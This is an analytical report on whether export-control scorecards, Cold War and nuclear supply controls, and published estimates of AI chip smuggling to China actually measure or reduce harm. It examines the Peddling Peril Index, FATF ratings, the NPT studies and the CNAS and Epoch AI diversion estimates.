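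Albright and colleagues write that their index "focuses on tangible outcomes rather than strictly capacities". That description fits the index's weights better than its indicators, probably because of the data available. The team began with about 150 candidate indicators and found that many depended on information that governments usually don't publish and sometimes even classify, such as how well their intelligence agencies can detect smuggling networks. The remaining indicators rely mostly on information that an outsider can look up for 200 places.

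The gap between 63 per cent for legislation and 42 per cent for enforcement is hard to interpret because the two groups contain different tests with no common scale, and one group may be harder than the other. The gap is consistent with the familiar complaint that states pass laws and then neglect them, but it would be stronger evidence if the enforcement score came from cases and inspections.

The 33-point rise between editions is also ambiguous. Albright and colleagues interpret it as slow but steady improvement, and they checked that scores also rose on the 99 indicators that had not changed. But some of the data were old, such as the 2019 World Bank figures on how easily people can start a business, a series the bank had discontinued. The institute also gives governments a full breakdown of their scores on request, and several have used it to look for quick improvements. This helps them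 but invites the problem that Goodhart described. A country could gain about 19 points, more than half of the worldwide rise, even if it stopped no shipments and only moved its control list to a prominent web page.

### The test against Russia's wartime supply

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made it possible to compare the scores with later events. In *A Strategic Challenge*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) looked up 31 countries in the 2021/2022 edition that had played some part in supplying Russia. BIS had named 17 of them as common transshipment points, where restricted goods passed through on their way to Russia or Belarus. The institute added Estonia, Finland and Latvia as further transshipment countries. It also included seven countries, among them the United States, Germany and Japan, whose dual-use goods had turned up in Russian military programmes. The last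 four, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria, had supplied munitions and military equipment.

The 31 countries averaged 728 points, against a world mean of 546 in that edition. The 17 transshipment countries averaged about 725 and scored above the world average in all five groups, including enforcement. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the countries through which goods leaked to Russia had better controls than the rest of the world.

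Much of this comes from how the researchers chose the countries. They picked countries that were involved, and a country is unlikely to be involved unless it makes or trades advanced goods. The seven manufacturers, which average 984 points, are on the list because their products are worth stealing. The world mean includes dozens of small states that score poorly and have little to divert. The index divides countries into three tiers: those that can supply materials and equipment for weapons of mass destruction, those that pose a transshipment risk, and the rest. None of the 31 countries came from the third tier, which has 86 members in the current edition.

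Comparing countries within a tier is fairer, and the results are mixed. Ten of the 17 transshipment countries were in the first tier, where they averaged 740 points. The average for the whole tier must have been above 800, since Albright and colleagues place India, with 701 points, more than a hundred below it. The transshipment countries in this tier therefore did worse than their peers, as one would hope if the index works. In the second tier, they tended to do better than their peers. Only 15 countries in that tier earned more than half the points in the 2021 edition, and five of them (Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan) were on the American list, compared with two of the roughly 40 countries that scored lower.

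Trade volume may explain the reversal. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are large trading hubs, and efficient customs procedures earn points in the index as well as attracting cargo, some of which smugglers will try to divert. A rate would allow for this:

diversion rate = value of controlled goods diverted ÷ value of controlled goods handled

Suppose a hub handles $10 billion of controlled goods and lets $100 million through to Russia, while a small neighbour handles $200 million and lets $20 million through. The hub looks five times worse by total value, but its diversion rate is 1 per cent, a tenth of the neighbour's 10 per cent. If countries with high scores had low diversion rates, the index would pass the test, even if those countries also had the largest totals.

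Nobody can calculate the rate exactly, because the numerator includes only detected diversion. A workable substitute might be to use trade statistics to compare the growth in a country's imports of restricted goods after February 2022 with the growth in its exports of the same goods to Russia. A researcher could then test whether the 2021 scores predicted which countries' trade changed most. The list of 31 can't be used for this test because it shows only whether a country was involved.

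The index may also have measured the wrong quality. It scores how competently a government runs its export controls, but Russia's supply depended at least as much on whether governments chose to use those controls against Russia. Of the 17 transshipment countries, the United States recognised only Taiwan as having committed to similar controls on Russia. In the other 16, customs officers may have had no domestic law under which to stop a shipment that the United States had banned. Albright and colleagues add that many of the goods Russia wanted were not on national control lists. A government can run a competent licensing system for nuclear equipment and decline to use it against Russia's imports of ordinary electronics.

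Albright and colleagues conclude from this result that even strong systems have weak points when a new threat appears, and that high-scoring countries have a sound base from which to improve quickly. They do not treat it as a failure of their index. They also see a gap between passing laws and enforcing them, noting that China, Brazil, India, Turkey, Uzbekistan, Armenia and Nicaragua all earned less than half the points for enforcement. That is weak evidence against those seven, because the average country earned only 42 per cent in the next edition.

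They suggest that a country's score can serve as a first indication of the risk that goods will reach Russia through it, because the scores correlate with a four-colour risk rating they gave the 31 countries. The correlation is partly built in, since they assigned one of the colours for lax enforcement records and enforcement is nearly a third of the index. A score could also mislead a supplier who relied on it. Armenia scored 786 points, 240 above the world mean, but the Senate investigators found a steep rise in American chip exports to the country.

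The scores then rose unexpectedly. In the 2023/2024 edition, according to Albright and colleagues, Armenia rose by 18 points to 804, Georgia by 101 to 827 and Kazakhstan by 118 to 842. The increases may reflect a real tightening of controls under Western pressure. But the index also rewards countries for receiving training in export controls, and the 2023 edition increased the points for it. Western governments have good reason to offer such training where they fear diversion, so a country could gain points because others considered it a diversion risk.

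### Separating law, results and exposure

A single total hides these differences, so some organisations report the parts separately. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, assessors rate a country's laws and institutions against each of 40 recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate how well the system works in practice on each of 11 "immediate outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low.

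The distinction between a country's laws and their results matters most where a law is easy to copy. FATF's Recommendation 7 requires countries to apply the Security Council's financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and a parliament can satisfy much of it with a well-drafted act. Immediate Outcome 11 covers whether those sanctions work, including investigation and enforcement. By August 2022, 126 countries had been evaluated under the 2012 standards. In the reports available for the 2023/2024 index, only two countries had a high rating on Outcome 11. If FATF averaged the two kinds of rating, a country could offset poor results with a well-drafted law.

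The Peddling Peril Index, by Albright and colleagues, used the effectiveness ratings only as extra credit because some countries had not yet been evaluated under the newer standards. A high rating on Outcome 11 earns 10 raw points, the same as belonging to both FATF and one of its regional bodies, while compliance with six selected recommendations can earn 65. This is fair to countries still waiting for an evaluation, but it means that the rating that most closely measures results counts for very little in the total.

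FATF's own ratings are not uniform either. Albright and colleagues found that the European regional body tended to grade compliance harshly, while the Caribbean and Latin American ones seemed more generous. Follow-up reports, which can raise a country's grade, rely more on what the country reports about itself. Even a high effectiveness rating is an assessor's opinion of a system and does not measure how much money reached a weapons programme.

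The TRACER index, a scorecard for sanctions, instead separates a country's institutional capacity from its exposure, which depends on its geography, its trade links and the kinds of goods that pass through it. This avoids penalizing a country for having a busy port or crediting a remote island for a clean record. The Russia study supports this design, although it was not intended as a test of it. The tiers of the Peddling Peril Index are a rough measure of exposure, and all 31 countries came from the two exposed tiers. The index's scores were much less useful for identifying which exposed countries would become routes to Russia.

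### What a scorecard for AI chips would inherit

A chip scorecard in the style of the Peddling Peril Index would be fairly easy to compile. Researchers could check whether each country licenses re-exports of advanced chips, publishes a control list, trains its customs officers and cooperates with BIS. The totals would mostly reflect laws and offices, so they would measure compliance more than any reduction in harm. A better design would report law, results and exposure separately, and would base the results on something like inspectors' attempts to locate a random sample of chips.

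Exposure would be the easiest of the three to estimate, though customs data would be a poor source. Albright and colleagues note that the product codes most countries use for trade are very broad and need further development for strategic goods. If a code covers both AI servers and ordinary computers, it can't be used to measure total AI server shipments, the denominator of a diversion rate. Shipment records from the few companies that design the chips would be a better source, if the companies released them.

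Chip controls also lack the shared purpose behind Resolution 1540. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the controls agreed in the multilateral export control regimes as "country-agnostic" and based on common security reasons. The American chip rules single out particular countries, and other governments may not agree with the choice. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, states increasingly created new controls alone or through alternative frameworks in 2025. This makes countries harder to score. For example, a data centre in a third country might rent its chips to a Chinese company without breaking any local law. Deducting points for this would measure agreement with American policy, but ignoring it would miss a form of access that BIS now restricts.

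Existing scores conflict with BIS's view of chip diversion. Of the five countries that the remote-access rule treats as high-risk, Singapore ranks fifth of 200 in the 2023/2024 Peddling Peril Index, Malaysia 40th and Brazil 50th, and Thailand earns more than half the points. BIS may be wrong about some of them, but the ranking is weak evidence either way because it reflects a country's nuclear trade controls more than who is using its data centres.

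## Historical studies of Cold War and nuclear supply controls

The enforcement figures and scorecards describe controls that are still in force. The Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet Union have ended, and researchers can now read some of what American analysts privately thought of them at the time. Controls on nuclear technology are also decades old, and several of the secret weapons programmes they failed to prevent are now known. If researchers can determine in hindsight whether a supply control works, they should have been able to do so in these cases.

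### Soviet technology and the problem of attribution

Congress introduced peacetime export controls in 1949. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined such controls as a tool of economic warfare, meant to reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify their cost to the country imposing them. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), there is little hard evidence, from the Cold War or since, on how well the controls on the Soviet Union worked.

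In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military, but that there was "no agreement on the degree or significance" of that help. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet semiconductor makers were eight to nine years behind American ones and had narrowed the gap by importing Western technology. It judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in the gap, and blamed Soviet production and management more.

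This is the problem of attribution, which means working out how much of an observed result comes from one cause among several. For Soviet chips it looks like this:

observed gap = gap without controls + gap added by controls

An analyst can estimate the observed gap by comparing Soviet and American products, but working out how much of it the controls caused requires estimating how far Soviet industry would have trailed without them. The CIA's estimate is compatible with a lag of eight years without controls, in which case they added a year at most, and with a lag of five, in which case they added three or four.

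The gap may well have been wide even without the controls. Xerox legally sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, but a 1975 survey found many unused years later, while 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that Western technology had brought only modest productivity gains because Soviet industry struggled to absorb it. If the technology the West sold made so little difference, withholding the rest may not have made much either. James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had always been pessimistic about the controls. The United States often failed to get other countries to join them, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

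None of this shows that the controls had no effect. If imports narrowed the semiconductor gap, as the CIA believed, blocking them should have kept it wider. Photocopiers are also a poor guide to military technology, since a government may take better care of its missile factories than of its office machines. The Soviet Union also acquired some Western technology illegally, presumably because it couldn't easily get it otherwise. Noren acknowledged that the CIA had struggled to measure those efforts.

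The effect of a supply control is hard to establish even when officials can point to a shipment they stopped. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which a group of countries agreed to help intercept weapons cargoes. Officials later credited it with more than 20 successes. Meier, in *Non-integrative arms control* (2008), considered this number hard to verify because the details were secret. The most famous success was the interception in October 2003 of the *BBC China*, a German-flagged ship carrying uranium centrifuges to Libya. Some argued that it persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up his weapons programmes. But officials admitted that the operation was part of a much longer effort against A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. So it is unclear whether the initiative caused the interception, and whether the interception caused Gaddafi's decision.

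### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. These are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. During the 1980s the inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities and accounted for the declared material, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb.

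In his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how other governments missed part of this effort. They had suspected Iraq's ambitions since the early 1980s because it was openly pursuing several nuclear technologies. But they did not learn about its gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until after the 1991 war, when Iraq disclosed the programme during an IAEA inspection.

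The earlier inspection results may have been accurate, but they were very weak evidence about whether Iraq was building a bomb. An inspection helps answer that question only if a country with a secret programme is less likely to pass than a country without one. If the secret work happens elsewhere, inspectors who visit only declared sites will find much the same thing in both countries, so a hundred clean inspections of those sites would have been hardly more informative than one.

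Attempts to deny Iraq the technology had mixed results too. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which could have been a source of plutonium, the other main bomb material. The attack was a success if measured by the number of Iraqi reactors, but Kemp thinks it strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it towards centrifuges, which are much easier to hide because they give off no heat or radiation that a satellite could detect.

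Export controls did not stop Iraq's work on centrifuges. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a set of case studies on smuggling methods, uses Iraq's programme of the late 1980s to illustrate how countries plan their purchases of nuclear technology. Experienced German engineers also gave Iraq technical help, which Kemp believes would have let it develop a useful centrifuge capability sooner. Iraq never built a bomb, but it is hard to say how much export controls contributed to that. They may have delayed the programme until the war intervened. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp suggested that Iraq's own political and bureaucratic institutions may have held it back, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. If so, there may be no clear way to separate the delay caused by the controls from the delay caused by Iraq's institutions.

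### The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The case for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty begins with its record. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. But India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, never joined, so the record may reflect which countries chose to join more than the treaty's effect on them.

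Suppose ten countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons. The other 90 join the treaty because they give up nothing they want and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The ten stay out and build bombs. Comparing members with non-members would then make the treaty look effective, although it has not changed what any country did.

The NPT makes a difference only to governments that would otherwise have sought nuclear weapons, and these are hard to identify. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes some governments that never wanted a bomb and others that did but joined under pressure, after which inspections and the threat of sanctions made it harder to pursue one. A country may also join under one leader and regret it under the next. All of them appear in the data simply as members, and all have reason to claim that they never wanted nuclear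 weapons.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most ambitious attempt to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from existing differences between countries that joined and those that didn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its measured characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that had similar estimates. In the matched sample, members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. They also found that the treaty made countries less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

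Earlier evidence of the treaty's effect was weaker. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagree partly because there are so few cases. Weapons programmes are secret, researchers argue about when each one began and ended, and reclassifying a handful of them can change a study's conclusion.

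CSIS considers the matched comparison the most credible statistical answer so far, but notes that researchers can match only on characteristics they can measure, which excludes a government's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a missing factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of their result. This makes most missing factors less of a concern, but private intentions remain one because they could plausibly have a very large effect both on whether a country joins and on whether it starts a weapons programme. CSIS suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term from econometrics for questions that the available data cannot answer however carefully researchers analyse them.

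Even a perfect version of the study couldn't isolate the effect of restricting the supply of technology. The treaty combines a promise, inspections, civilian cooperation and political pressure, and comparing members with non-members measures their combined effect.

### Centrifuges and countries that did not need imports

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, formerly secret American and British government studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

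According to his chapter in the Sokolski volume, 17 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do little to control. Fourteen developed these to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. Where the dates are known, developing a basic centrifuge ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. The early American and British programmes did it in about 15 months with no more than 15 technical staff. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people on the project.

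Other specialists disagree about the countries that matter most. According to the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign procurement. If so, better controls might have stopped them. Kemp accepts that these countries bought abroad but doubts that they needed to. He says Pakistan and Iran had programmes before they received help and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. He even thinks the design Khan stole from the Netherlands slowed Pakistan down, because it was so difficult to build.

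This disagreement is about a counterfactual, and the unaided programmes are Kemp's best evidence for his side. They are imperfect evidence, since many belonged to countries with strong engineering industries, such as Britain, Sweden and Japan. They were also not entirely unaided. Almost all the programmes that began after 1960 drew on reports by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war, which the US government released between 1958 and 1960. The United States then tried to make centrifuge research secret worldwide, but the basic information was already public. The history therefore shows that late secrecy failed, but not how long earlier secrecy would have lasted.

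Kemp's sample also has a selection problem. He examined a longer history to avoid generalising from recent smuggling cases alone, but all 20 countries he studied acquired centrifuges. The sample therefore excludes any government that never tried because controls made the project look too expensive or too risky. If controls had discouraged 30 other governments, the histories of these 20 could look the same.

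The same chapter suggests why most accounts may nevertheless overstate the role of smuggling. Foreign intelligence services were watching Khan, so his customers were easier to discover. The Soviet Union, which didn't need him, opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of the Soviet plants only after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. Programmes that relied on smuggling were probably much more likely to be detected than those that didn't, so a list of known cases would exaggerate the share of proliferation that export controls could have prevented.

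Kemp would keep the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he considers them useful for restricting more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Peter Jenkins, in a largely favourable response, agreed that policy should rely less on restricting supply and more on influencing what governments want. But he doubted that one article would settle a dispute that has divided American specialists since 1945.

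Kemp's findings are compatible with those of Fuhrmann and Lupu. Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build weapons. Kemp puts this down to good relations with countries such as the United States, the absence of serious threats and a widely shared norm against nuclear weapons. The treaty could have strengthened that restraint even if export controls did little to limit capability. A country's capability may therefore be a poor proxy for the harm it will do.

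### Scoring cases of economic pressure

A more recent study, *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), compares technology controls with other kinds of economic pressure. Kilcrease examined 20 past and current American cases for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research organisation, and divided them into older embargoes, modern sanctions, technology denial and trade coercion. She assessed every case on the same 11 criteria commonly associated with success, compared the cases on each criterion, and derived nine principles for policymakers. One is that the United States needs the cooperation of every country that shares control over the goods, whether ally or adversary. Another is that targets will always adapt.

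Her definition of economic pressure includes measures meant only to limit another country's capabilities, not to change its behaviour. It therefore covers chip controls, but it also means that different kinds of measures have different criteria for success. A tariff succeeds if the other government gives way, while a technology control can succeed even if that government remains as hostile as before.

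Kilcrease chose major cases that varied in their methods, dates and effectiveness. This selection is useful for studying how campaigns differ, but not for estimating how often they succeed, because the proportion of successes depends on which cases she picked. Twenty cases are also too few to separate the effects of 11 criteria. If campaigns with strong allied support also tended to have clear goals and plenty of staff, the comparison could not show which of these mattered. The United States applied pressure in every case, so there is no comparison group of similar disputes without US pressure.

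Hindsight can also bias the scores. Someone who knows that an embargo failed may find its goals vague and its allies half-hearted, but might have judged the same documents more favorably if it had succeeded. Scorers could reduce this bias by using only evidence from before the outcome was known, although experts would still know how the Cold War ended. The ongoing cases are less prone to this bias because their outcomes are not yet known.

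Kilcrease's second principle is that governments should decide in advance what would count as failure. For current controls, this offers better protection against reinterpreting the aim after seeing the result. A government could announce, for instance, that a chip control will have failed if military laboratories in the restricted country can rent a specified amount of computing power two years later.

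### What carries over to AI chips

Studies of AI controls face much the same attribution problem. If Chinese models are a year behind American ones, chip controls may be responsible, but so may differences in funding, staff or management. The Soviet experience is a poor guide to how much of such a gap chip controls would cause. Soviet industry used much of the Western technology it obtained badly, and a country whose companies use imported chips well has more to lose when the supply stops.

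Selection is also a problem in evaluating chip controls, though it probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons could easily join the NPT, which makes the treaty look effective. The United States, however, decides which countries face chip controls, and it tends to restrict those it already regards as threats. A simple comparison would probably find more hostile military use of AI in the restricted countries, even if the controls had reduced it.

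End-use checks on AI servers have much the same limit as the Iraqi inspections. A check can confirm that every server is in its declared data centre without revealing what the customer rents elsewhere.

Kemp's argument applies only partly to AI. The requirements for a basic centrifuge have barely changed since the 1960s, while most countries' industries have improved. Advanced AI chips also keep improving, so a country that learns to make last year's chip is still behind, which matters to an army trying to keep up with a rival. But some misuse, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, needs only a fixed level of capability, which makes it much more like the centrifuge case. Once that capability is widely available, staying a generation ahead does little to prevent the fraud.

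The outcomes are also very different. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear test is usually hard to hide. There are exceptions, such as a 1979 flash over the South Atlantic that Leonard Weiss, another contributor to the Sokolski volume, attributes to an Israeli test. But the disputes concern only a few events, which specialists can examine individually.

AI misuse is frequent, varied and often hidden. A researcher with thousands of cases a month should be able to detect a much smaller change than Fuhrmann and Lupu could with a handful of weapons programmes, but only if the share of misuse that is detected stays steady or the researcher can measure how it changes. There is also no obvious unit for adding up a forged invoice, a stolen database and an army's targeting software.

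## Smuggling cases and estimates of diverted chips

The number of chips that reach forbidden buyers is closer to the purpose of the controls than any count of licences or laws. It is also harder to establish, because smugglers try to leave no record. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, and their method, material accounting, is a useful standard for judging estimates of smuggled chips. For each plant and period, they calculate a balance:

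material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left, but inspectors measure 108 kg. The 2 kg difference means little if their measurements are often wrong by that much, but if they are seldom wrong by more than 0.2 kg, the plant's operator has to explain the loss. The method covers only declared material, as the Iraqi case showed, but for that material it gives inspectors an estimate of how much is missing, with a known margin of error.

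Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are whole objects with serial numbers and can be counted with almost no measurement error. But hardly anyone has the figures needed to do the accounting.

### What a balance for chips would need

Chip and server makers usually know who bought from them first, but servers may then pass through several distributors. Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, that American export law gives the makers little reason to find out where the servers end up. They also say that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks a clear picture of how much smuggling occurs, where it happens and who the main people involved are. Checking the chips inside China is harder still, because Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly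 limit what American investigators can do there.

Governments along the route may not know much more. In November 2026, after reports that a restricted server had turned up in Shanghai, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), his government admitted that it had no specific law to stop chips from being re-exported.

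Grunewald and Fist propose a register that would record receipts and shipments. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items abroad within three months would have to report the serial numbers, new owner and new location to BIS. A smuggler could file a false report, but a later check of the serial numbers might expose it. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills, which would make these movements easier to trace.

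The closing stock could come from location verification, which establishes roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a query and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most about 400 km away, and therefore not in China. A smuggler can only lengthen the reply time. To ensure that the reply comes from the chip itself, the chip must hold a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. Grunewald and Fist think designers could add location verification to controlled chips through a firmware update.

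In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on restricted chips within six months. Exporters would have to tell BIS if location checks no longer confirmed that a chip was outside the countries of concern. These reports would provide a nearly direct count of missing chips, although some of the chips would be broken or disconnected rather than smuggled.

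Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on the ability to verify how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power, but do not provide that ability. Ansari thinks hardware-level governance should meet the standard that nuclear inspectors apply, which is to make tampering evident rather than impossible.

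### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Without a balance, analysts have to extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They modelled two routes. In the reseller route, many sellers in China obtain fairly small numbers of chips through shell companies abroad. In the cloud route, a real cloud company in South or South-East Asia orders chips in bulk and sends some of them on to China.

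| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 38 to 150 | About 70 sellers found by reporters and in the authors' own searches |
| Chips per reseller per month | 17 to 1,000 | Orders described in news reports |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 | Assumes at most a quarter of the providers in a country |
| Chips ordered per front per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | Assumes that fronts avoid orders large enough to attract attention |
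| Share of those chips diverted | 40% to 99% | Rough assumption about what a front could hide |

A computer drew a random value for each input, multiplied the values and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of totals. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that the reseller route was the only major one in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used both routes, and about a 5 per cent chance that the framework was wrong.

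The estimate depends mostly on how many chips each reseller sells per year. With 70 resellers, the bottom of the range (about 200 chips each) gives about 14,000 chips a year and the top (about 12,000 each) gives 840,000, which covers almost the whole published range. News reports suggested an average near the bottom. Grunewald and Fist extended the range upwards because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. This is reasonable, but it makes the median depend heavily on a judgement about large orders that nobody has seen.

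As a partial check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applied to all the listings, these averages imply a total of about 100,000 chips. They warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest sales probably never appear online. Two resellers may also advertise the same stock, and stock on one date doesn't measure sales over a year. The listings are therefore a poor guide to the size of the market, though they are good evidence that it exists.

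Earlier guesses were far lower. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) put that year's smuggling in the hundreds of chips, or plausibly the low thousands. For 2024, it gave a 50 per cent chance of more than 12,500 chips if smugglers made a concerted effort, a figure less than a tenth of the later median estimate. The flow may have grown faster than expected, or the new reports may have revealed more of it. Smuggling was probably substantial, but the later estimate's range is so wide that the same method could not have detected a fall from 140,000 chips to 70,000 the following year.

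Others who repeat the figure can leave out this uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites "an estimated 140,000" smuggled chips in its case for legislation but omits the range.

### Newer estimates

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates how much was smuggled up to the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. A Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H100 and H200, counts as more than two H100-equivalents.

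Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first started with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI compiled a list of alleged diversions totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and then divided it by a detection rate. It used a median rate of 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60. There was no measured rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its choice partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

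The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters detect. As a rough calculation, if 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent, and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's range from this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate could therefore account for nearly all of the width of that range, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is not enough to determine the rate.

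Epoch AI also estimated sales inside China by adapting the CNAS reseller model to allow for much larger sellers during a few months of 2025 and for buyers who bypass the resale market. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion method. The similarity of the medians is only limited support for either estimate because the ranges are very wide and some cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions, which narrowed the final range. The narrower range is justified to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent, but both estimates would be too high if, for example, reporters had exaggerated the same deals.

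Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, produced another estimate by projecting the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI compares all three, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
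| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

These three estimates are not independent, since Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025 when measured in chips, but tripled when measured in computing power, because smugglers switched to more powerful chips.

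### What the cases add

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the alleged smuggling of at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. According to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*, prosecutors alleged that a network of US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty, and the authorities detained two other men. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from that company as probably having reached China. Epoch AI's figures for other cases imply a price of $25,000 per chip, which would make these chips worth about $44 million, a little more than a quarter of the $160 million.

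The largest case so far concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. By April 2026 prosecutors had indicted several of its employees over $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary that allegedly passed them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically places only $510 million of servers in China, in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the intermediary's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. The amount is uncertain by a factor of about five, from the $510 million specifically identified to the full $2.5 billion.

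Cases also show how smugglers get past inspections. Grunewald and Fist describe a $120 million order, reported by The Information, for about 2,400 H100s. A broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, then rented data-centre space to hold the chips so that Nvidia's staff would find them there if they came to inspect. The chips went to China some weeks later.

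Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the nearest thing to a public test of material accounting for chips. Bloomberg's reporting, quoted by Epoch AI, gives imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. With no opening stock and no recorded shipments, the balance is:

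136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

That discrepancy is far too large to be a counting error, but it does not establish that the chips are in China. Some may have been in storage, at sites Nvidia did not visit, or with lawful buyers. Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

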